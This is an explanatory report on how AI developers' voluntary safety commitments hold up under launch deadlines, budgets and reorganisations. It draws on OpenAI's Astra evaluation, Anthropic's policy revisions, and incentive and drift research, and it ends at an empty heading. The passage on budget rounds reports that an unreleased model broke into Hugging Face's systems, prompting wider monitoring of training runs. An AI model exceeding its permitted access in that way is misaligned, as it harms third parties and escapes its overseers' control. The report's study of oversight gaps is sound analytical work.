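# How organisations keep voluntary safety commitments under pressure from budgets and reorganisations

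## What a voluntary safety commitment is and what presses on it

A voluntary safety commitment is a safety promise that no law requires an organisation to make. It may be public, such as a pledge to a government, or internal, such as a rule that managers set for their own staff. Companies that build advanced AI have worked largely under such promises since 2023. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, fund safety research and, in the strongest cases, stop work under certain conditions. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, sixteen companies promised not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set beforehand.

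Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, chose a voluntary policy partly because the risks were changing quickly. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as an attempt to deal with risks that did not yet exist when it was written. When the first version came out in September 2023, language models were mostly chat programs. By early 2026 they browsed the web, ran code and carried out long series of actions on their own. A company can revise a promise much faster than a legislature can amend a law, which is useful when the hazard keeps changing but also lets the company revise the promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

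### The basic terms in one case

Most of the vocabulary comes up in a single episode at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2026.

OpenAI has had a safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework, since December 2023. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it does when it finds them. The abilities on OpenAI's list include skill at cyberattack.

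A company tracks a model's progress with evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. That summer OpenAI was evaluating Astra, a model it had not yet released. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on an existing benchmark of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

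A threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra did meet it, the first of its models to do so.

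A release gate is a point in development that a model may not pass until it meets stated conditions. Before OpenAI releases a High model, its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, this requirement also applies during development. OpenAI therefore paused the Astra work that fell short of its new security rules, delayed parts of the release, strengthened the safeguards, and on 1 September judged them good enough to go ahead.

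The sequence roughly followed the framework, but OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests and decided that it could proceed. It said it would bring in government agencies and some AI safety organisations to test the model, but the decision remained with the company.

### Who promised what

The first large set of public promises came in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more firms signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), the companies agreed to have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, reward people who report flaws, and publish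 reports on what each major new model can and cannot do. They also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, research risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Some of this is concrete enough to check, but some is too vague, such as the statement in the seventh commitment that companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

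The July text covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so a company that released a model slightly behind the leaders had no obligations for that model. The administration changed the test for the September signatories. Their version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applies to any model more powerful than the signing company's own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the government created no mechanism for monitoring the companies' actions, and that voluntary measures carry no penalty for inaction.

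The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul on 21 May 2024, are more demanding. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each signatory was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable and describe what the company would do if it reached one. Signatories also promised to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. This is one of the few public AI pledges to mention staffing and money, though without specifying an amount. Signatories could change their approach if they explained the change publicly.

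Several companies already had frameworks by then. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Conditions for halting work matter most under pressure, and not all the policies have them. Nine contain conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. All twelve have some provision for changing the policy.

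Only some of these safety commitments are still voluntary. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require large developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, and companies have responded by documenting their legal duties separately from their voluntary commitments. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal duties in California and the EU, and kept the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document, and Anthropic (2026) still calls the Responsible Scaling Policy "a voluntary framework". The White House pledges were to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI has since been revoked, but, as Wang and colleagues note, nobody revoked the companies' commitments.

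### Three pressures

Inside a company, a safety commitment competes with other things the same managers want. The competition intensifies when a launch date approaches, when managers divide up the budget, and when a reorganisation changes who works for whom.

A launch date puts pressure on a safety commitment because many safety checks need a nearly finished model, and by then people are waiting for it. OpenAI's framework had been in force for more than two and a half years before any model reached its Critical level, so the clause covering that level had little effect on the company until August 2026. For two weeks, OpenAI then paused training of the models it meant to release next at the reinforcement learning stage, in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks. It held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training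 for two weeks* (2026) describes the two-week pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of development over safety.

In a budget round, a company divides money, computing power and posts for the period ahead. Safety work needs all three, and it is easy to underestimate how much computing power it needs. After one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, OpenAI extended its automatic monitoring to many more training runs and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, not of OpenAI's total. The monitoring needs this computing power continuously, so at every budget round somebody can ask whether 10% would be enough.

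A reorganisation changes which teams exist, who leads them and what they work on, but it need not weaken safety work. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to projects that include alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports the move and a delay of at least six weeks to the next model. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay and presented it as a way of holding the company to a higher standard. That makes it more a decision by the present management than the result of a rule, and a later management could move the staff back.

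### How a promise fails without anyone renouncing it

Companies that fail to keep a safety promise rarely announce that they are abandoning it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows no framework for six of the twenty companies that eventually signed the Seoul promise to publish one, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI.

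At least four different things can have gone wrong inside the company in these cases, and they need different fixes, even though the cases look alike from the outside.

A voluntary safety commitment may have no owner, meaning a named person who answers for it and has the authority and means to carry it out. If a duty is assigned only to "the company", no particular person is responsible for chasing a late test result, and a duty shared by three departments may not get done at all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that even the fuller frameworks of that year sometimes lacked "clear decision authority".

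Or the promise has an owner and no funds. Then the work shrinks to whatever the owner can afford, and the promise stays on the website in its original size. On OpenAI's estimate, for example, a team that promised to monitor every risky training run, but received only half of the 20% overhead, would have to leave some runs unwatched or watch all of them less well. (Money was not the reason OpenAI gave for its own gap. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that monitoring was not running on the model that broke out because the company had underestimated what it could do.)

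An organisation with enough money can still run short of time. It may then run an evaluation in days instead of weeks, and rushed testing tends to miss some of a model's abilities. In a review of its first year under its policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The delay was trivial, and the company says it used the extra days to improve the tests. It then lengthened the interval from three months to six, to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". That may well have been the right decision, but it also shows how readily a company that has trouble meeting a deadline can rewrite it.

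The remaining way is to change the wording, which is the hardest to judge because a company can fully keep the promise it has rewritten. OpenAI initially said it would release no model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to allow the release of a "high risk" model after suitable precautions, and that it would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released something similar. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, citing "heightened competition" as part of the reason, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

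Some rewrites, though, strengthen a commitment. OpenAI announced another revision in August 2026 because the text, most of it from 2023, no longer fitted the models the company was building. The rules it had brought in by then were stricter than the old ones. If the commitment could not be amended, the old gaps would have remained.

### What counts as keeping a commitment

A company keeps a safety commitment when it does the promised work on time, with people able to do it, and the result can change a decision.

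The first parts of that are fairly easy to recognise when the promise is specific. Anthropic, for example, set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an in-house method of finding ways around its models' safeguards. The method had to do at least as well as all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programme for such discoveries combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with the outsiders' findings from April to September. The goal had a deadline and a measurable standard, although Anthropic measured the result itself.

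It is harder to see from outside whether a result can change a decision, and the early commitments hardly covered this. Ee and O'Brien pointed out the gap in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, within weeks of the White House announcement. The companies had promised to red-team their models, but the text did not specify how the findings would affect release, or whether senior people had to hear them before deciding. A company could test a model thoroughly, release it whatever the testers found, and still comply with the letter of its commitment.

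## Why shared duties lose to deadlines and budgets

In most companies, whoever runs the safety tests that inform release decisions also has other work to finish. Several teams would benefit from these tests, but running them is no team's main job, and each team has its own deadline. Economists, management researchers and safety engineers have each explained why such work tends not to get done, and none of their explanations assumes that people are careless or think safety is unimportant.

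### One team's share of the benefit

Suppose an evaluation takes 100 hours of work and prevents a loss of 300 hours, such as the time staff would spend withdrawing and repairing a faulty model. Five teams would share the loss equally, at 60 hours each. The evaluation would save the company 200 hours overall, but a team that runs it alone spends 100 hours to save itself 60. If another team runs it, the first team saves its 60 hours without doing the work. Each manager's team therefore does better by not running the evaluation, whatever the manager expects the other four to do. If all five managers reason this way, nobody runs it and the company loses 300 hours.

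Economists call this free riding. An owner who answers for the whole 300 hours has no such problem, because spending 100 to save 300 is an easy choice. (Whether naming an owner helps real companies is a question for evidence, and arithmetic can't settle it.)

The five teams could also split the work at 20 hours each, which would leave every team 40 hours better off. But someone has to propose the split and chase late teams, and this is another job that would benefit all five but that none of them is required to do. Each team also has a reason to hold back, because if the other four do the work at 25 hours each, they still come out 35 hours ahead, and the fifth gains 60 hours without contributing.

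A team will run the evaluation alone if its share of the loss is larger than the time the evaluation takes. If a loss of L hours is spread equally over n teams and the evaluation takes c hours, the condition is L/n > c. In this example, the condition holds for one or two teams, and three teams would break even. A company may therefore run a test while it is small and drop it after growing, even though the test is worth as much as before. The evaluation can still get done when the loss is shared unequally, because a team that stood to lose 150 hours would run it out of self-interest, even as one of five teams.

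Real losses are also uncertain. The 300 hours may be the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of losing 3,000 hours, in which case a company that skipped the evaluation would lose nothing nine times out of ten.

### Measured work and unmeasured work

A similar competition goes on within one person's working week. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is a schoolteacher. Tests can measure pupils' basic skills but are poor at measuring curiosity or creative thinking. The question is what teachers will do if their pay depends on test scores.

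In a simple version with two tasks, the worker puts effort t₁ into the measurable task and t₂ into the other. The employer sees a score for the first task, equal to t₁ plus a random error with variance σ², and sees nothing for the second. It pays a fixed wage β plus a rate α for each point of the score. The worker dislikes risk to a degree r, so a wage that depends partly on luck is worth less to the worker than its average. If C is the personal cost of effort, the contract is worth this much to the worker:

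αt₁ + β − C(t₁ + t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The worker divides effort to make this as large as possible. The worker minds an hour on either task equally, because C depends only on the total, but only t₁ brings in money. With any α above zero, the worker therefore puts all their effort into the measured task, and t₂ is zero. If the job is worthless to the employer without the second task, the best α is zero, which means a flat wage, even when the score is perfectly accurate. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a point and that, within that limit, they will divide their time as the employer asks, so a flat wage still gets work done.

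The result is milder when the tasks compete only partly. The best rate of pay for the measured task is then

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task gets harder for the worker as effort on it rises, and C₁₂ describes how much harder effort on one task makes extra effort on the other. When the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive, and the more valuable the unmeasured task is, the less the employer should pay for the measured one. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and stronger rewards for the measured task help both.

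Managers at an AI company can measure a release date to the day. They have much more trouble measuring how hard an engineer searched for ways around a safeguard, since a search that finds nothing may mean that the safeguard is good or that the search was poor. A strong reward for shipping on time leads even an engineer who cares about the search to spend less time on it. Paying engineers by the number of evaluations they complete could also backfire, because quick, shallow evaluations raise the number fastest. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve the teacher's own rating.

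In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer can change who does what as well as weaken rewards. With two identical workers, they find that the employer should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job and the hardest into the other, and attach strong rewards only to the first. They also find that the employer should never make two workers jointly responsible for the same task, because rewarding both on the same noisy measure makes both bear risk when one would do. This holds even without free riding. Both results assume that the employer can divide the work freely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom concede that sometimes it can't. A worker paid for speed can always take less care over the same piece of work, and the people who train an AI model make many of the choices that affect its safety.

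### Why cutting prevention looks like a success at first

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains why managers often learn the opposite of what they should when neglected safety work begins to cause trouble. It draws on a decade of research, with more than a dozen case studies of companies that tried to improve how they worked, in industries from semiconductors to oil. The title comes from an engineer at a car company.

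In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and its capability, or how much it produces per hour. Maintenance, training and process improvement build capability, which declines without them. When output falls short of the target, managers press for more work. People first skip breaks and stay late. Once they can't work any more hours, they cut maintenance and training, and output rises again because capability takes a while to decline.

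Suppose a team has 40 hours a week and spends 32 on production and 8 on upkeep. Each production hour yields one unit, so the team makes 32 units a week. Under pressure it drops the upkeep and makes 40. If its capability, or output per hour, then falls by 3% a week, the team still makes slightly more than 32 units a week after seven weeks, and about 31 after eight. If the manager then restores the 8 hours of upkeep, output drops at once to about 25 and takes some time to recover. A manager who judges by weekly output would therefore think the cut was working for nearly two months, and then think that reversing it was a mistake.

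Repenning and Sterman call the first half of this pattern "better-before-worse". A shortfall leads a team to cut maintenance, which lowers its capability and causes the next shortfall, and the team responds with more cuts. The same loop can run the other way, with fewer breakdowns leaving more time for maintenance, which reduces breakdowns further.

Managers can get stuck relying on pressure because they see the output but not the shortcuts. In one illustration by Repenning and Sterman, a manager wants six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies pressure. Workers find two hours by wasting less time and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees a gain of six hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the benefit of pressure by a factor of three. People who rescue late projects then get promoted, and they tend to promote others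 like themselves.

In 1991, the chemical company DuPont spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. Years of cost cutting had reduced planned maintenance, so mechanics spent their time on breakdowns. A team at the company turned a computer model of the problem into a game in which staff could watch a plant get worse before it got better. At the plants that had adopted the game-based programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants that had not, they rose by 7%. The early adopters may have been better run to begin with, so the programme probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Company-wide cost cutting later removed many of the people the programme needed, despite its success.

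Neglect is a worse problem for safety evaluations than for pumps because it is harder to notice. A neglected pump eventually breaks and somebody has to mend it, but an AI company with outdated test software may get cleaner results than before because the tests no longer find anything.

### Drift towards the limit

Repenning and Sterman describe a single operation, but many accidents involve several, each of which has made a reasonable saving. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) draws on decades of research at a Danish laboratory to explain how these savings can combine to cause an accident.

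Rasmussen pictures work as movement within a space bounded by bankruptcy, unacceptable workload and unsafe operation. Rules never settle every detail, so people try slightly different ways of doing the job. Management's constant pressure to cut costs pushes them away from bankruptcy, and their own wish to save effort moves them away from unacceptable workload. Through many small variations, these two pressures tend to move the work towards the boundary of unsafe operation.

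Good safety design can hide that edge from people who would stop short of it if they could see it. Hazardous systems usually have several defences, so that one can fail without causing an accident, and nothing visible happens when someone weakens one. How far a department can safely weaken its own defence therefore depends on what other departments have already done to theirs, which it may not know. In an AI company, the team that shortens an evaluation may be counting on monitoring after release, while the team that cuts back the monitoring is counting on the evaluation.

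Rasmussen's main illustration is the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge in 1987. The shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier. Trucks carried excess loads, and the ferry took too many passengers. Managers moved the ship to a port whose berth required a different docking procedure, and they put the crew under time pressure. Separate departments made these decisions, and none of the people involved could easily see how they combined. Rasmussen concludes that such accidents need only a trigger, and that if one crew member's slip hadn't set this one off, something else would have later.

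It is hard to know how common this drift is, because Rasmussen worked backwards from disasters. An investigator who does that will nearly always find earlier shortcuts, but companies that took similar shortcuts and had no accident don't appear in the court reports.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke up in January 1986. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights, although the design did not allow for such damage. Each time, engineers examined the damage and found grounds for treating it as an acceptable risk, and the next flight went ahead. Vaughan called this "normalization of deviance". Rasmussen described people moving closer to a fixed limit, whereas Vaughan described the people responsible for the limit gradually moving it, through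 proper meetings and with the paperwork in order, until they regarded as normal something that would once have stopped a launch.

A run of good luck makes it easy to drop a safety check. Suppose that skipping a check raises the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 5% per release. A company that always skips it will still get through ten releases without a serious failure about 60% of the time, compared with about 90% for a company that always does it. People deciding whether to check the eleventh release may find ten clean releases persuasive, but they are only weak evidence that the check is unnecessary.

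Rasmussen doubted that "safety culture" campaigns could stop drift for good, because they work only while somebody keeps pushing against cost pressure. He thought it more promising to show people where the limit is and let them practise working near it. The thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are an attempt to show where the limit is, but they work only as well as the evaluations that measure how close a model is to them.

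### Injuries at firms that just meet their forecasts

The best statistical evidence that financial pressure pushes out safety comes from data on workplace injuries. When a listed company's earnings fall even slightly short of analysts' forecasts, its share price may drop sharply. eBay's fell 22% after it missed its forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent per share. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) examined whether workers get hurt more often when managers strain to meet these forecasts.

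The researchers couldn't directly observe firms straining to meet earnings forecasts, so they looked at firms that had met the forecast exactly or beaten it by no more than two cents, reasoning that many of these had made a special effort to get there. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, they matched these results to injury records that American workplaces had filed with the federal safety regulator from 2002 to 2011. The data covered 868 firms and more than 35,000 yearly records from individual workplaces, and excluded financial firms and regulated industries.

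The median injury rate was 4.24 cases per 100 employees at firms that only just met their forecasts and 3.69 at the others. Caskey and Ozel found a gap of 5 to 15% after allowing for other differences between the firms. They put it at roughly 12% in their summary, *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017).

Two further findings suggest how the injuries come about. Among firms that narrowly met their forecasts, injuries were higher where each employee produced more and where the firm had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Employees seem to have worked faster or longer with less support. The second finding is weaker because company accounts don't show safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel had to infer it from a broader category.

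This is a correlation, and firms that land within two cents of a forecast may differ from others in ways the control variables don't capture. But other studies have found similar patterns. The UCLA Anderson Review cites Thomas and colleagues (2022), who found that American firms close to their earnings forecasts released about 15% more toxic material than firms well above or below theirs. It also cites Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020), who found that workplaces head office could easily visit normally had fewer violations, but had more when managers were under pressure to meet an earnings forecast.

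Firms also have fairly strong reasons to prevent workplace injuries even under pressure, because injuries are common enough to measure, firms have to report them, and the injured person is usually an employee. AI evaluations mostly guard against events that are rarer, harder to trace to a missed test, and likely to hurt people outside the company. Pressure would probably weaken AI evaluations more than it weakens injury prevention, though nobody has measured this.

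### What people in AI companies report

Research on AI companies consists mainly of interviews and surveys, and most of it concerns "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who work in industry. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Studies from the first years of the field, such as Rakova and colleagues (2021), already reported this.

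The count shows how widespread the complaint is but not how much work companies drop, and staff in many support functions would probably say that their company undervalues them. The situation is also changing. Deng and colleagues found that earlier studies often described a gap between companies' principles and their technical teams' daily work. More recent studies report formal internal policies, steering committees and wider use of testing tools.

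Product managers are a good group to ask about the remaining gap because they work between senior management and the people who build the product. Ali and colleagues (2023) found that ethics specialists inside companies saw product managers as the people who decided, and spent much of their time negotiating with them for resources. The specialists often won support by presenting an ethical measure as a way to improve the product.

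Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 product managers, mostly at technology companies, and surveyed 303 people in product roles for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. Many of the interviewees didn't think the decision was theirs. One described the number of teams and approvals that come before a launch and added, "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this". This is close to the five-team example, except that this manager believed another team had done the work, and so could leave a gap without being selfish.

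Another manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff", which is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict about the pull of measured work. In the survey, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle and 46% a lack of resources or tools. The most common obstacle by far, at 77%, was that people weren't clear what responsible use of AI would look like. Better incentives would not fix that, because a duty has to be defined before anyone can be rewarded for doing it.

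Respondents were more likely to have adopted practices that need fewer resources. About 47% had taken steps to protect private data, which one person can often do alone. Only 25% had audited an AI tool and 14% had red-teamed one, both of which usually need a team and a budget. Clear incentives were associated with greater use of the practices that need more resources, but Smith and colleagues found no reliable link between incentives and two that need fewer, protecting data and documenting how a system works.

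Every practice was more common where senior managers were committed, and also where there was a written policy. The largest figure in the survey is for red-teaming, where the odds were about 14 times as high with a policy on generative AI. I would not rely on the exact number, because only about 43 respondents had done any such testing. The same people reported both the policy and the practice, and a company's concern for safety may explain both.

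### When teams keep a shared duty

Many shared safety duties survive these pressures because reputation, professional pride and fear of being sued give people reasons to keep them. How much these incentives help depends on whether they reach the people who would have to do the work, and reach them in time.

Safety sometimes pays for itself. The MIT Sloan Management Review (2024) recounts how Paul O'Neill, as chief executive of the aluminium company Alcoa, made safety the first priority and set a goal of zero injuries at all 342 of its facilities. To prevent injuries, managers had to understand and control the manufacturing process, and costs fell while quality rose. Six years later earnings per share had risen more than 600%. Other causes may have contributed, and O'Neill was unusually determined, but the mechanism is plausible. It corresponds to a negative C₁₂ in Holmstrom and Milgrom's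 formula, where careful work on one task makes the other easier. Some AI safety work also has this effect. For example, a test that shows when a model ignores instructions is useful to the people who sell the model. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons does much less for the product, so commercial benefit won't be enough to justify it.

Fear of liability works best when the costs come promptly and fall on the people responsible for the decision. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between earnings pressure and injuries in American states where injuries raised employers' insurance premiums more. Among the firms under pressure, injury rates were 4.8% lower at workplaces in those states. Firms that relied heavily on government contracts also had fewer injuries, and such firms can lose their next contract because of a poor safety record.

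People outside the company may bear much of the harm from an AI accident. Suppose that 250 of the 300 hours of loss in the earlier example fell on them. Even an owner answerable for the company's entire loss would then weigh 100 hours of work against 50 hours of loss, and would skip the evaluation. A lawsuit can make the company pay for the harm to others, but only if the victims can trace the harm and the company has the money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work? (2025)* points out that many leading AI developers are start-ups with large revenues and enormous losses, whose managers have to think about survival as well as the race with competitors. A possible judgment several years away does little to deter a company that needs new funding next year.

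Professional pride motivates a good deal of work that incentive schemes don't record. About 80% of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed had taken at least one step towards responsible use, often with little encouragement. Pride seems to sustain small steps better than large ones, since a conscientious engineer can check an output but can't approve a month's delay. Most AI companies also promise little to support it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks (2025)* scored twelve companies' frameworks on, among other things, their plans for building a culture that takes risk seriously. Eight scored 10% or lower on culture. Nvidia scored highest, at 75%, for plans such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs. These scores measure only what companies have written down, so a company's culture may well be better than its score.

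People outside management can also make a neglected duty visible. The relation between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker in heavily unionised industries, where unions negotiate safety measures and check that employers keep to them. The analysts whose forecasts create the pressure also seem to help. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety? (2021)* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, and the relation was stronger where internal governance is weak or few workers belong to unions. Managers of firms with more analyst coverage were also more likely to mention safety in calls with investors. The harm seems to come from investors closely watching one number that managers can hit by neglecting something else, rather than from investor attention in general.

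Sometimes a group keeps up a duty without assigning it to one person. Smith and colleagues cite a study of German start-ups by Sloane and Zakrzewski (2022), in which ethical practices took hold where people treated them as both an individual and a collective responsibility. Those firms could draw on habits of group decision-making well established in German companies, and Sloane and Zakrzewski warn against assuming that such habits exist elsewhere. Judging by the five-team arithmetic, sharing a duty might also work when the group is small, each team can see whether the others have done their part, and they all expect to keep working together, so that a team that holds back this time can expect the others to do the same next time.

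## Writing the commitment and the rule for changing it

People can check whether a company has done its part only if the promise says specifically what that part is. A company that promised "We will test our models thoroughly before release" could test for one afternoon and claim to have kept its promise, and nobody could show otherwise.

A checkable promise names the act, the quantity and what it is a share of, the date or event that makes it due, the owner, the evidence the company will publish, and who may amend it. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised "sufficient resources" for managing severe risks, which settles almost none of this. Here is one way to turn it into a promise that an imaginary company could visibly break, with made-up figures:

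| Part | Wording | A visible breach |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The company will test each new model for the four dangerous abilities listed in the annex, | It releases a model after three of the tests. |
| Quantity | using at least 2% of the computing power that went into training that model, | The published figure is 1.2%. |
| Date or trigger | and will start at least 30 days before any customer gets access. | Testing began 12 days before. |
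| Owner | The head of evaluations confirms in writing that the tests are complete. | The model is out and there is no signature. |
| Evidence | Within 14 days of release the company publishes the start date, the computing power used, the results and any test it skipped. | Nothing has appeared by day 15. |
| Amendment | Only the board's risk committee may change these terms, and only for models whose training has not begun. | Managers apply new terms to a model already in training. |

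Most problems in writing a commitment come from the quantity and the trigger. A percentage is unclear unless the text states what it is a percentage of. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged one research team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. If a company's computing power later grows tenfold, 20% of the old total is only 2% of the new one.

If a commitment depends on a trigger such as "when a model can help build a biological weapon", rather than on a date, somebody has to decide whether the trigger has been met. That person usually works for the company that would have to pay for the safeguards. Anthropic has struggled with this problem throughout the history of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

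A dated text that stays online is useful even after the company has met its goal. Anthropic has kept the February 2026 wording of its goal to outdo outsiders at finding ways around its safeguards, next to the result it announced in October. The goal covered safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used reward programmes that tested the biological ones. That may be a reasonable shortcut, and because the original wording is still online, anyone can see it and ask about it.

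### Three days late

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was precise enough for the company to tell when it had broken it. In October 2024, Anthropic reported four lapses. It had run one round of evaluations late. Its evaluations had left out elementary techniques, such as letting a model try many times and keeping its best answer, or prompting it to reason step by step. It had replaced the sample tasks in its test of how well a model works on its own, although on one reading the policy required an amendment first. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish a sixfold buffer, a safety margin in scale between the model being tested and one that might be dangerous.

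Anthropic dealt with most of these lapses by changing the rule. Version 2.0 of the policy, which took effect the same day, raised the three-month limit to six months. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that version 2.0 also turned the sixfold buffer into an informal estimate. Anthropic replaced a rule about using 1% of computing power to draw out a model's abilities with a general duty to match the efforts of likely attackers. It left the standard unchanged only for the missing techniques, where it started tracking its own gaps.

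A one-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay, so the delay can't justify doubling the interval. Anthropic's stated reason, that the short interval led to rushed tests, is stronger, and the missing techniques support it. The company also kept the requirement for a new assessment whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) has grown fourfold. At ninefold growth a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example elsewhere in the policy, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. At 81-fold growth a year, it takes less than four months, so the compute requirement comes first and the longer interval has less effect.

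One way to tell whether a change repairs a commitment or loosens it is to ask whether the next breach will be harder to see. A six-month interval is as easy to check as a three-month one, so by this test the new interval was mostly a repair. The other changes loosened the commitment. An outsider with the figures can check whether a company used 1% of its computing power, but would struggle to check whether it tried as hard as an attacker would. Anthropic argued, correctly, that specific methods go out of date, but it could have updated the number. If rushed work was the problem, it would have made sense to pair the longer deadline with a firmer rule about effort.

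### A footnote in May 2025

Seven months later, Anthropic narrowed a security rule shortly before it had to comply. At the time, the policy matched dangerous abilities with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third level, ASL-3, included a standard for protecting model weights from theft. That standard already made an exception for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very skilled employees acting for a government. Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, on 22 May.

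Anthropic gives a substantive reason in its changelog. The main danger at this level was that many people would get help with weapons from an unguarded model. That is more likely to result from a trick that defeats the safeguards everywhere than from an employee stealing the weights, which few employees could do anyway.

The reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic could have made the argument in October 2024, when it revised this standard, including the list of attackers it had to withstand. Because the change came eight days before the deadline, people may suspect that the company was behind on its security work. There is no public evidence that it was, and amending the standard earlier would have avoided the suspicion.

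### The rewrite of February 2026

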